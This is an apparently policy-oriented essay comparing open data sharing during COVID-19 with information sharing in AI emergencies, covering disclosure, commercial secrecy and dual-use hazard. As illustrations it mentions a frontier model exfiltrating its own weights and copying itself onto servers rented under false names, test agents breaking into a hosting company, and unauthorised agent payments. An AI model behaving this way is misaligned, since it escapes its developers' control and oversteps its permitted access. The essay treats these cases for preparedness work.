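# Commercial secrecy, hazardous information and open coordination in AI emergencies: the comparison with COVID-19

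## The question and the terms it needs

Open coordination means responding to an emergency by publishing data and findings for anyone to use, with no central body assigning the work. Scientists responded to COVID-19 partly in this way. On 10 January 2020 Edward Holmes of the University of Sydney posted the genome of the new coronavirus online for a consortium led by Yong-Zhen Zhang of Fudan University, according to Garrison-Morton's *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome*, an entry in a bibliography of medical history. By 13 January anyone could download it free from GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, as NCBI's *Novel coronavirus complete genome from the Wuhan outbreak now available in GenBank* (2020) announced. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had developed a diagnostic test within a week of the posting, according to its *Initial Public Health Response and Interim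 Clinical Guidance*.

An AI model that starts to misbehave leaves outsiders much less to work with than a virus does. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, normally keeps the model's weights to itself. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it and alter it. The company also tends to hold the logs of what the model did. Every country a virus reaches can collect its own samples (the CDC soon uploaded a genome from the first American cases), but outsiders can't collect samples of a model that stays on one company's servers. Even in planning for AI emergencies, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments strengthen the security around weights. Open-weight models are the exception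 because anyone may download their weights, but nobody can recall the copies.

Could responders to an AI emergency work as openly as virologists did in January 2020? Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, already uses COVID-19 in its work on AI governance as an example of an "improvised" crisis response, alongside the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017. The case against openness is that the makers of the best models are rivals with secrets to keep, and that some of the information responders need would also help attackers. Both claims are plausible, but they stay vague until someone specifies which information is at stake and who would receive it.

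### Emergencies, control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm that its developer cannot contain alone. The containment condition matters most for a study of information, because if the developer can switch the model off and repair the damage itself, the response doesn't depend on what outsiders know.

Other writers set different thresholds. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which "loss of control" means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This threshold is deliberately very high, so that the plan covers only catastrophes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also covers less severe cases. A "deviation" causes some harm or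 inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, while "bounded" loss of control can do great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. Most deviations would not count as AI emergencies, but most cases of bounded loss of control probably would. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US federal government, focuses instead on "time-sensitive" threats. Time pressure also makes the pandemic a tempting model, because information is much less useful once the damage is done.

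A control incident is a different and often smaller event. The term comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. (The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order told them to, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) In a control incident, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own, takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaches the limits its operator set. If an attacker plants text that redirects the agent, its actions count as instructed, so the attack falls outside the definition. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

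In a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. If a thief breaks into a developer and copies a model's weights, that is a cybersecurity incident, but if the model copies its own weights to an outside server unprompted, it is a control incident. One event can be both, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A control incident can also involve no hacking, for example when an agent makes a payment nobody authorised. The distinction is recent even inside the US government. In May 2026 a computer scientist at NIST, the standards agency, was still presenting a working definition in which AI was the victim or target (Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*).

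The distinction between a control incident and a break-in matters for disclosure because a company reporting a control incident has to describe its own product's behaviour rather than an intruder's wrongdoing. It also affects who responds. An article in The Strategist, an Australian security-policy site, argues that officials who sort AI incidents under cyber frameworks will call in the wrong people and have them follow the wrong procedures. One of its examples is a model that coaches users through making biological weapons, which involves no breach of any computer system. If the model did what an ill-intentioned user asked, that isn't strictly a control incident either, but it could still be an AI emergency. The comparison with COVID-19 therefore has to cover misuse as well as runaway agents.

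### What responders might want, and who might receive it

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines how ready governments are using a case in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Six kinds of information could help, and they differ a great deal in how much revealing them would harm the developer or help an attacker.

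| Item | In the case of the escaped model | What a responder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Word that a model has left, and when | Start looking |
| Description of the behaviour | It rents servers under false names and copies itself again | Recognise it |
| Logs and transcripts | The time-stamped record of its commands, outputs and reasoning | Reconstruct the event and check the developer's account |
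| Technique or flaw | The misconfigured permission it slipped through | Find the same hole elsewhere, or exploit it |
| Remedy | A patch, or a rule that detects the copies | Protect a system without knowing the rest |
| Model weights | The model itself | Run it, probe it and test countermeasures, or misuse it |

A responder may need some of these and not others. A cloud provider might be able to cut off the copies with an alert and a decent description, without seeing a transcript. Needs also change as the response goes on. Gruetzemacher separates detection, verification, response and recovery. An alert helps with detection, logs are most valuable for verification, and a remedy is of little use until someone knows what has happened. The coronavirus genome has no exact counterpart in the table because it served as both a description of the threat and the raw material for a first remedy, the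 diagnostic test.

Open coordination requires telling the public, but a developer could instead tell a closed group, a government, or one affected party, such as the cloud company in the example. A trusted consortium is a closed group of organisations that share sensitive information under agreed rules. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, runs one.

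Other researchers already distinguish between the audiences for shared information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies separately on what they share with other companies and with government, and for sharing with other companies it counts only information that goes beyond public disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing among peers, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from reporting to an authority, which usually runs one way and is triggered by a specific event. Both differ from incident response, the real-time work of containing the damage, and receiving a report doesn't give a government the means to act on it.

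Six items and four audiences make twenty-four combinations, and only the six in which the public is the audience count as open coordination. A developer that gave the cloud company everything it needed within the hour but told the public nothing for a month would not have coordinated openly, though it might have coordinated very well.

Disclosure delay, the time from the first harmful action to the first notice, therefore means little unless the audience is specified. In that example it is an hour for the affected party and a month for the public. Sometimes the gap is intentional. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, an established practice in computer security, means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public after an agreed interval. Structured access, a middle option between handing over a model's weights and refusing access, lets outsiders use or inspect the model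 or its records under set conditions without receiving a copy.

### Commercial secrecy and dual-use hazard

Commercial secrecy means that a company withholds information to protect its trade secrets, its advantage over rivals or its reputation. Logs, for example, may reveal trade secrets about how a developer builds and directs its models. Advantage over rivals is a wider category than trade secrets, because a company can also lose ground by revealing that its next model is unsafe and will therefore be late.

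Legal exposure is the messiest of the four. A report may lead to a fine or a lawsuit, a contract may forbid it, and companies that exchange information with competitors have to consider antitrust law. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists antitrust concerns, liability and contractual constraints as barriers that research on information-sharing should address. Companies' fear of antitrust law may well be greater than the actual risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that it isn't clear that legitimate safety collaboration would break existing law, but that the perception of a prohibition could keep companies from taking part.

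The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. The Forum is an industry body with an obvious interest in saying that penalties discourage candour, but independent research supports the point. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and dams. It concludes that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because the two goals require conflicting designs. A voluntary channel to a regulator fails if the people who should use it expect to be fined. The four commercial motives should be considered separately because they respond to different measures. A safe harbour, which protects those who report in good faith, could remove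 much of the legal exposure without changing companies' reasons to protect trade secrets.

Dual-use hazard would exist even if nobody made money from AI. Dual-use information is knowledge that serves both protection and attack, and an information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The obstacle is real when publishing what defenders need would give attackers something useful that they don't already have. (If they have it already, silence mostly hurts the defenders.)

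Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, comes close to separating the two obstacles, commercial secrecy and hazardous information. For each kind of information that the British and American AI safety institutes might share with their counterparts abroad, she asks whether it is proprietary and whether a leak would advance capabilities or endanger national security. If the answer to either question is clearly yes, the information isn't shared with the network by default, though a trusted ally might still receive it. Under this test, the institutes could easily share definitions of an AI incident, but not model weights or detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Some safety work is also awkward to share, because the methods evaluators need to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities would also help someone who wants to use those capabilities.

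Two thought experiments help separate hazard from commercial secrecy. If the developer were a public laboratory with no rivals, investors or lawsuits to worry about, anything it still withheld would be withheld because of hazard. The second experiment keeps the company as it is but supposes that the information is useless to any attacker, so that only commercial reasons for withholding it remain. An alert that a model has misbehaved will often be embarrassing but harmless, while a trick that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model may be dangerous without being any company's secret. The weights of a leading closed model would be withheld in both experiments, so a refusal to release them is almost no evidence of which reason was decisive, even though weights are the first thing that the contrast with a virus genome brings to mind. A company can also describe an embarrassing detail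 as dangerous, and outsiders can't easily check without seeing it.

### Silence that neither obstacle explains

Sometimes information about an incident isn't shared because nobody has it yet. Late detection undermines both open and confidential sharing, and Gruetzemacher expects that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can make decisions. A developer may also know only part of what happened. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ran ten incidents through a procedure for deciding which events deserve international attention. In one class of case, the developer can see the triggering event, such as the theft of weights or a model's help with a weapon, but cannot see the harm because it happens outside the developer's systems. They trace such blind spots to missing data, missing definitions and badly drawn thresholds. Wei and Heim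 also found no consensus, as of July 2025, on how to define an AI "incident".

Someone may also know about a problem but have no agreed channel for reporting it. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) describes a case from ordinary computer security in which the organisation at fault was itself the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. A researcher at the security company GitGuardian found the agency's internal cloud keys in a public code repository. The researcher had no commercial reason to hide the problem and tried to report it, but nine notification emails went unanswered, and the warning got through only after a reporter became involved. CISA conceded that its reporting channels "were not well defined".

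The same thing could happen with an escaped model. Mengesha and colleagues ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers would stop it. In their pilot, the response to some loss-of-control scenarios depended on 12 of the 13 government capabilities they had rated. None of the 12 had a substitute, so one gap could make the whole response fail. They rightly treat these results as tentative, because the full list has 65 capabilities and each of the 13 had at most two ratings. But a developer that published everything at once would still run into gaps in government capabilities.

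The remaining explanation for silence is that nobody had a duty to report. Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, as making the theft of a model's weights a reportable critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. On that reading, a developer that saw no such harm could comply with the law without reporting the theft. This explanation is harder to distinguish from commercial secrecy than the other two, late detection and a missing reporting channel, because whether a company reports without a legal duty may depend on how strong its reasons are for hiding the incident. Late detection or a missing channel can keep a developer silent even when it is entirely willing to report.

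## What was shared openly during COVID-19, and why

### How the first genome came out

By the time Holmes posted the coronavirus genome, at least six groups in China, including his own collaborators, had sequenced all or most of it. The earliest seems to have been Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory. Doctors in Wuhan had sent it samples because their own tests couldn't identify the pneumonia they were seeing. Holmes's *The discovery, origins and evolution of SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2021) dates the company's result to 25 December 2019, while the Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) says the company had pieced together most of the genome by 27 December. The company alerted officials in Wuhan. Word that SARS was back soon spread across Chinese social media without the sequence.

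On 28 December Lili Ren, a virologist at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, submitted a sequence to GenBank, which the US National Institutes of Health runs, according to a US health department letter reported by CNN. Her sequence was "nearly identical" to the one that another Chinese researcher published two weeks later, according to South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*, but Press Herald reported that it was never publicly available on GenBank. The two-week gap only partly supports the conclusion of Republican leaders of the House committee that obtained the letter, who took it as proof that nobody can trust the Chinese government's data. The government did stay silent, but a Chinese scientist had sent the sequence abroad almost at once, and it remained unpublished in an American database. Her group submitted a corrected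 version in early February, according to The San Juan Daily Star, so a defect in the original may have delayed it.

Zhengli Shi's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had a draft of almost the whole genome by 2 January and a complete, confirmed version by 6 January, according to Quammen's *How Virologists in China Worked to Warn the World About COVID-19*. Quammen, who interviewed Shi, attributes her silence to caution, because the first published SARS genome had contained mistakes. The Associated Press instead attributes it to a confidential notice in which China's National Health Commission forbade laboratories to publish on the virus without authorisation. Commission officials later said they had wanted to prevent an accidental release of the pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it in parallel. Checking for errors can explain the wait until 6 January, but the notice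 explains the delay after that much better. China's disease-control agency, China CDC, also had a complete genome on 3 January, according to its own scientists (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *A Novel Coronavirus Genome Identified in a Cluster of Pneumonia Cases*).

Yong-Zhen Zhang's laboratory in Shanghai received seven samples on 3 January and had the virus's genome 40 hours later, on 5 January. That day Zhang wrote to the health ministry that the virus was probably respiratory and that people should take precautions. A day later China's top health official ordered Zhang's laboratory closed, according to Associated Press' *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* (2024). Fortune's *How an overlooked scientific feat led to the rapid development of COVID-19* (2020) recounts that Zhang spent the next six days meeting health officials while his submission to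 GenBank awaited review. He has said that he didn't know about the ban on publishing but worried that officials would object.

By then scientists elsewhere were publicly asking for the data, as CIDRAP's *Pressure builds on China to share info on new coronavirus* (2020) reported. One such call, on Twitter, prompted Holmes to act. He told Powell, in *Sydney Uni's Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit*, that he had helped write the paper about the genome but didn't hold the data. He rang Zhang, who was on a plane about to take off for Beijing, and Zhang told his laboratory to email the file to Sydney. Holmes then phoned Andrew Rambaut, a Scottish biologist who ran the virus evolution forum virological.org, according to AusDoc's *Professor Eddie Holmes*. The genome was online 52 minutes after Holmes received it. Sequencing had taken less than two days, so most of the delay was neither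 scientific nor technical.

The post on virological.org, dated 10 January but published early on 11 January by universal time, is the earliest release that nobody disputes. GISAID's *Data availability, 21 March 2023* (2023), a statement by the database that came to hold most coronavirus genomes, says that China CDC made genomes available there shortly after midnight on 10 January, less than 48 hours after obtaining its first sequences. That doesn't fit China CDC's own date of 3 January for its first complete genome. The Associated Press reported that the state laboratories published only on 12 January, in a hurry, after Zhang had gone ahead. Quammen dates China CDC's submission to late on 9 January, so one possible explanation for the conflicting release dates is that the genomes reached GISAID before its users could see them. Quartz reported that GISAID's statement itself caused controversy.

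### What the delay cost

Designers of tests and vaccines could work from the virus's posted genetic sequence, without a physical sample. A PCR test detects short stretches of a virus's genetic code, so its designers have to know that code. The CDC relied on the posted sequence to develop its test quickly. Vaccine designers wanted the part that encodes the spike protein, which the virus uses to attach to human cells.

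Before the release, scientists at Chulalongkorn University in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, but they had no Chinese genome to compare it with. Thailand reported its first confirmed case on 13 January, two days after the release. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, argues that access to the sequence in late December would have made both tests and vaccines available sooner. The outbreak's rapid growth supports his argument. The Associated Press cites retrospective Chinese data in which the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January. At a steady rate, it would have doubled about every four days, or roughly twice in the nine days between Shi's draft and the public release.

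Earlier publication would not necessarily have prevented those infections. Chinese authorities didn't warn until 20 January, nine days after the genome was public, that the virus spread between people, although Holmes says he and Zhang thought this was obvious from the start.

The genome was first released through a phone call and a web forum. *Why open science is critical to combatting COVID-19*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, instead says that the full genome came out as an open-access article in The Lancet, barely a month after the first patient entered hospital in Wuhan. That article is probably Lu, Zhao and colleagues' *Genomic characterisation and epidemiology of 2019 novel coronavirus* (2020), which The Lancet published on 30 January, almost three weeks after the forum posting. Even the preprint (a draft posted before peer review) from Zhang's group, Wu, Zhao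 and colleagues' *Complete genome characterisation of a novel coronavirus* (2020), came about two weeks after its data. Journals do deserve some credit for later openness. The OECD's comparison with SARS is more useful. The equivalent delay in 2002–03 was five months, largely because of an information blackout, so even a flawed release in 2020 was a great improvement.

### Sixteen million genomes, many of them late

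The number of shared genomes grew enormously after the first were released. GISAID held more than 63,000 complete genomes by 10 July 2020, according to *Geographical and temporal distribution of SARS-CoV-2 clades in the WHO European Region*. *Trends and impacts of SARS-CoV-2 genome sharing* reports that about 308,000 were contributed in all of 2020, 6.2 million in 2021, 7.6 million in 2022 and 1.9 million in 2023, a total of 16.0 million from 222 countries and regions. Most of this growth was in GISAID, which sets conditions on reuse, rather than in the fully open archives. On 21 March 2022, GISAID held 9.4 million sequences and GenBank, which is fully open, held 4.0 million, according to *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data*.

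Papers also appeared quickly. CORD-19, a dataset of research for machine analysis, had 57,000 entries when the OECD described it, although it covered related coronaviruses as well as COVID-19. The OECD judges the rush of preprints largely positive but illustrates the risk with a paper on the bioRxiv server that wrongly suggested the virus might be man-made. Other scientists spotted the error, and the paper was gone within hours. Quammen describes what appears to be the same paper, with its claim of an "uncanny similarity" to HIV, and a weak but peer-reviewed journal study linking the virus to snakes. Peer review evidently did not guarantee quality in January 2020, and open criticism could catch errors faster.

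The speed of sharing is harder to judge than the volume. Several studies measure the time between collecting a sample and depositing its genome, and their medians vary widely.

| Samples | Median days from collection to deposit |
|---|---|
| Influenza A/H3N2, collected in 2019 | 74 |
| SARS-CoV-2, WHO European Region, to July 2020 | 40 |
| SARS-CoV-2, United Kingdom, to May 2021 | 16 |
| SARS-CoV-2, rest of Europe, to May 2021 | 25 |
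| SARS-CoV-2, United States, to May 2021 | 26 |
| SARS-CoV-2, Japan, to May 2021 | 79 |
| SARS-CoV-2, Canada, to May 2021 | 88 |

The influenza figure, from *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, is a fair baseline for what laboratories did before the pandemic. Most of the coronavirus medians are shorter, but the early ones are too low because a study that ends in July 2020 leaves out samples collected by then but deposited later. *Evaluating Data Sharing of SARS-CoV-2 Genomes for Molecular Epidemiology* finds much longer delays for samples from the first year, averaging 100 to 200 days even on the fastest continents, before the average fell below 100 days worldwide in 2021. Averages also run higher than medians when a few deposits come very late. In the European data to July 2020, only 8% of genomes were public within two weeks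 of collection, which is a long time in an outbreak that can double in days.

The country medians come from *Intelligent open science* (Johnson, Loffreda and colleagues, 2022), a study of viral genome sharing commissioned by the British government. The medians are based on an earlier analysis of GISAID. Johnson and colleagues used 106 of the 295 sources they identified and consulted 24 people through interviews and focus groups. They conclude that laboratories shared genomes faster and more widely than ever before, but in many cases too late, too partially or with too little accompanying information to help the emergency response. I would put more weight on the lag figures than on the consultation behind this conclusion, because the participants were chosen for being available and willing, and only three came from low- and middle-income countries.

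A country could share most of its sequences and still share them slowly. Japan made 95% of its reported sequences public, but with a median lag of 79 days. Canada was also slow, and it made only 26% public, the lowest share in the G7. More than a third of 62 countries had uploaded fewer than half of the sequences they reported. Johnson and colleagues warn that countries count sequences differently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

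Local health officials sometimes got sequencing results promptly even when public release was slow. *Implementation of genomic surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 in the Caribbean* describes a laboratory that, within a week of sequencing, sent 85% of results to the health body that had supplied the sample. It uploaded 67% of its sequences to GISAID more than three weeks after generating them, so scientists tracking variants across borders had to wait.

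### Why people shared, and where they didn't

Five things might explain the openness that did occur: public funding, a small file that everyone could use, academic credit for being first, existing databases and norms, and a shared threat. Nobody ran an experiment on any of them, so the next best test is to look for cases where one was missing and see whether people shared less.

Public funding mattered mainly because laboratories had to sequence genomes before they could share them. One academic told Johnson and colleagues that emergency money took almost a year to reach their laboratories. Poorer countries also shared less of what they did sequence. Among lower-middle-income countries, 56% uploaded less than half of their sequences from the most worrying variants, against 27% of high-income countries. But public funding did not get the first genome released. Three state laboratories had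 it and withheld it under an order not to publish, and a government that pays for research can usually forbid its release. Secret deals with firms and cronyism also crippled China's testing capacity in the early days, according to Associated Press' *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021).

There is a stronger case that the genome was shared because the file was small. The copy of the virological.org post in Garrison-Morton lists it at 31.5 kilobytes, so Zhang's staff could email it and any laboratory could open it. Larger data about the same virus was shared less. The raw reads, the fragments that software assembles into a genome, can run to hundreds of gigabytes, and *Building up a genomic surveillance platform for SARS-CoV-2* notes that most laboratories deposited only the finished genome. After the genome was public, China took at least two more weeks to give the World Health Organization (WHO)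 detailed information on patients and cases. Politics was part of the reason, but patient data was also harder to release. Zhang could release a genome with one phone call, whereas nobody could do that for clinical records scattered across hospitals, and privacy law restricted those records in many other countries too. Small size and usefulness were clearly not enough to get the genome released, though, since several laboratories had already held the same file for days.

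The desire for academic credit both encouraged and discouraged sharing. The Associated Press blames the delay in releasing the genome on tight control of information and competition within the Chinese public health system. Once Zhang had published, the state laboratories raced to release their own sequences the next day. Rivalry seems to have sped up the later releases more than the first. Researchers normally hold data until their paper appears, and Johnson and colleagues found that they still did so in a significant number of cases during the pandemic. Many preferred GISAID to the open archives because it let them keep rights over their data and receive credit when others used it.

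People who expected punishment instead of credit had good reason to keep quiet. Chinese researchers collected genetic data at the Wuhan market in early 2020, but the data became known only in 2023, when they posted it and then took it down. A former China CDC official told the Associated Press that the head of the responsible institute had to retire over the release. This claim rests on one anonymous source, but it fits what ten researchers and health officials said about continuing pressure on scientists.

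Sixteen million deposits would have been impossible without databases and norms that predated the pandemic. Laboratories had already agreed on a plain-text format for genomes and knew where to send them. Britain then added a consortium of four public health agencies and 16 academic institutions. At one site, where the sequencing laboratory was next to the testing laboratory, the consortium could produce a genome within 24 hours. This close coordination is probably one reason for the British median of 16 days. Case statistics had no comparable foundation. The OECD points out that countries defined "confirmed cases" and "deaths" differently, which made the published numbers hard to compare. Norms alone had limited effect. In January 2020 funders, journals and others signed a pledge to share data rapidly, but Johnson and colleagues conclude that such calls didn't produce a wholesale change in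 practice.

The existing databases were also poor at raising the alarm. Ren's sequence reached GenBank two weeks before the genome became public, and Zhang's was still awaiting review there when Holmes phoned him. Checking submissions before release helps an archive keep accurate records, but a discussion forum with almost no procedure worked better for raising the alarm in the first days of an outbreak.

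I find the last explanation, that everyone shared the threat, the least convincing in its simple form. The virus threatened every country, yet median delays ranged from 16 to 88 days. At the start, when sharing mattered most, officials in Wuhan may have seen a local scandal that could lose them their jobs, as others had lost theirs after SARS. Later the danger was common to all, but whoever reported it first suffered the consequences of reporting. In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana detected the Omicron variant, and WHO designated it a variant of concern within three days of the first genome going online. Dozens of countries announced travel restrictions the day after the variant became public, and Cape Town alone lost 56,000 hotel bookings. Tulio de Oliveira, one of the scientists who identified the variant, asked in a post that Johnson and colleagues quote, "[W]ho will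 share early data again?" Countries that depend on tourism had an incentive to hold back, and Thailand made public only about 10 to 15% of its Alpha, Beta and Delta sequences, although limited capacity could account for some of that.

Of these conditions, only the genome's small size and its usefulness to every laboratory are properties of the information, while funding, credit, databases and norms depend on institutions. The shared threat is partly institutional, because biology determined whom the virus could infect but governments decided whether to punish the country that reported it. An alert about a misbehaving AI model, or a rule for detecting its copies, could be as small and as widely useful as the genome was, whereas a developer's logs are more like patient records. In January 2020 the genome had both properties as soon as it was sequenced, but releasing it despite institutional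 barriers still took an individual decision by Zhang and Holmes.

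## Secrecy and hazardous knowledge within the COVID-19 response

In January 2020 any vaccine maker could download the coronavirus genome for free, but no company published full instructions for manufacturing the leading vaccines. Companies also held the phone-location data that governments wanted, and the largest genome database set conditions for its users. The genome itself was dual-use information. The COVID-19 response, which serves as a model for AI emergencies, therefore involved both commercial secrecy and hazardous information.

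### Vaccine designs and manufacturing know-how

Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized the sequence of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after the virus's genome became public. Moderna and Pfizer published their trial protocols that September and their main results in December, but withheld individual participants' records. The vaccines' sequences stayed private only until March 2021, when researchers at Stanford read them from the residue in used vials and posted them online.

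Vaccine companies shared their manufacturing know-how under contract with partners they chose. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines consist of messenger RNA, a strand of genetic instructions, wrapped in tiny particles of fat. Producing them reliably by the million takes a great deal of unpublished detail about mixing, purification and quality control. BioNTech shared its know-how with Pfizer, and Moderna with the Swiss manufacturer Lonza. AstraZeneca, whose vaccine used a different technology, worked with the Serum Institute of India.

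In May 2020, the WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), which invited companies and laboratories to license patents, data and know-how to any qualified manufacturer. Pfizer's chief executive dismissed the idea as nonsense. The pool received its first licence, for an antibody test, only in November 2021, from Spain's public research council. The National Institutes of Health added 11 technologies in May 2022, and the Taiwanese company Medigen offered its vaccine in August 2023, after the WHO had declared the global emergency over. None of the companies behind the most widely used vaccines took part. Most of the contributors were public bodies with no market to protect, which suggests that commercial secrecy was the main obstacle. Fear of misuse is unlikely to explain the refusals, since a vaccine recipe is of little use as a weapon.

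In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other makers of pandemic vaccines "while the pandemic continues". The promise released no new information, because patents are already public documents, and it didn't oblige Moderna to teach anyone its process. In March 2022 Moderna limited the pledge to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries, and that August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech, seeking damages for sales after the change.

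It is unclear whether commercial secrecy slowed the response or mainly made the distribution of vaccines less fair. Defenders of the companies can point out that Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than eleven months after the release of the virus's genome, and that no project with open know-how was faster. The industry also argues that the prospect of profit funded this rapid development, and that shortages of materials and trained staff limited production more than a lack of shared manufacturing know-how did. The profit argument is weaker for Moderna, which received about $1 billion from the US government for development.

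The opposing view is that a response is slow if it reaches most of the world late. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A WHO-backed project in South Africa gives some idea of how much the missing know-how delayed other producers. In February 2022, the Cape Town company Afrigen announced that it had made laboratory batches of an mRNA vaccine from Moderna's published sequence, without Moderna's help, but it didn't expect to begin human trials before November. Afrigen had to work out everything beyond the sequence for itself, and by the time it could have supplied anyone, the worst of the shortage was over.

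On this evidence, secrecy did little to delay the invention of the vaccines but probably delayed new factories. It is hard to say by how much, because other things also held up supply. India stopped most vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, and manufacturers everywhere were competing for the same filters and lipids.

An AI emergency might avoid part of this problem, because defenders can easily copy a software patch or a detection rule without learning how to manufacture it. But if the best remedy is a closed AI model, anyone who wants to use it depends on the developer, much as Afrigen would have depended on Moderna.

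### Phone data that companies did share

Technology companies were more willing to share data on people's movements. Early in the pandemic they began releasing aggregated records from phones and apps, which could in principle show whether people were obeying a lockdown. Buckee, Balsari and Schroeder (2022), in *Making data for good better*, judged that, with some exceptions, such digital tools had little impact on the emergency. They had helped run the COVID-19 Mobility Data Network, whose researchers analysed company data and sent local health officials updates every evening for several months.

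They describe three sets of barriers, and only the first is mainly about ownership. Companies and researchers had no working relationships before the crisis, so they improvised data-sharing agreements, and most data stayed in private hands. Second, the data that was released lacked common standards and information about its biases, and only specialists could process it. Third, local health departments had neither the staff nor the expertise to find what was useful in it. Secrecy also contributed to the second barrier, because companies used proprietary methods to anonymise and aggregate the data, which often made it less useful to epidemiologists. Privacy was a legitimate reason to anonymise and aggregate the data, and it would have applied to a public body as well.

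Buckee and colleagues recommend investment in people with their own mix of skills, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Still, their negative finding is easier to believe because it concerns a project they worked on. Britain may be one of the exceptions, where *Domestic and international mobility trends in the United Kingdom*, an analysis of Facebook data, reports that its results informed government decisions. That is compatible with Buckee and colleagues' account, because they found the least benefit where public agencies had the least capacity.

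The sharing was also fragile. *COVID-19 is spatial*, written in the first year of the pandemic, calls the use of such data "occasional, ad hoc and opaque". By December 2022 the technology companies were laying off thousands of staff, and *Data for good can't be a casualty of tech restructuring* (Buckee, Balsari and Schroeder, 2022) warned that voluntary data programmes are usually among the first to be cut.

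These data probably resemble an AI developer's logs more closely than patient records do, because a company keeps them for its own purposes and outsiders struggle to interpret them. A government without analysts who knew the format would learn very little from a developer's transcripts. Buckee and colleagues propose negotiating access and methods before a disaster, which would address both ownership and the capacity to interpret the data.

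### GISAID's conditions and their price

Under the strict definition of open coordination, even genome sharing was only partly open. GISAID is free, but users have to register under their own names and credit the laboratories that deposited the data. They may not pass the data to anyone who hasn't accepted the same terms.

These conditions address a grievance that predates COVID-19. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird-flu samples to the WHO's network after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Yet Indonesia was one of the first countries to agree to share data through GISAID, whose mechanism its health minister considered "fair and transparent", according to EncycloReader, a mirror of Wikipedia. The conditions give some protection to depositors who fear that others will publish or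 profit first, and let them see who has access.

The conditions still seem to appeal to depositors. GISAID (2026) calculates that the average country shares 90% of its coronavirus sequences through GISAID alone. This average gives a small island as much weight as the United States, and habit could explain some of the continued use. But the figure fits what Johnson and colleagues heard from depositors, many of whom wanted to keep rights over their data. Without the conditions, laboratories might never have shared some of these genomes.

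The drawback of GISAID's rules is that users depend on whoever enforces them. In 2021, Science's *Coronavirus sequence trove sparks frustration* reported that a dozen scientists had described opaque admission procedures, unexplained interruptions and threatening legal letters to the journal's reporters. In March 2023 GISAID suspended the researchers who wrote a report on the origin of the pandemic, then lifted the restrictions a day later in what it called a show of goodwill, according to Science Chronicle's *GISAID temporarily lifts ban on authors of Zenodo report* (2025). A second investigation by Science that April raised the possibility that GISAID had cut off researchers in retaliation for criticism. GISAID denied this and said it was working to improve its governance, according to South China Morning Post's *Global virus database pledges clarity*.

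The most damaging dispute began on 1 October 2025, when GISAID stopped the data feed behind Nextstrain, a project that publishes family trees of viruses so that anyone can follow new variants. Bedford and Neher (2025), in *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses*, say GISAID told them that its resources were limited and that too few people were downloading Nextstrain's data packages. They reply that the packages were a by-product of work whose main purpose was the public website. Nextstrain (2025) counted more than 36,000 unique visitors to the site in the seven months before the feed ended.

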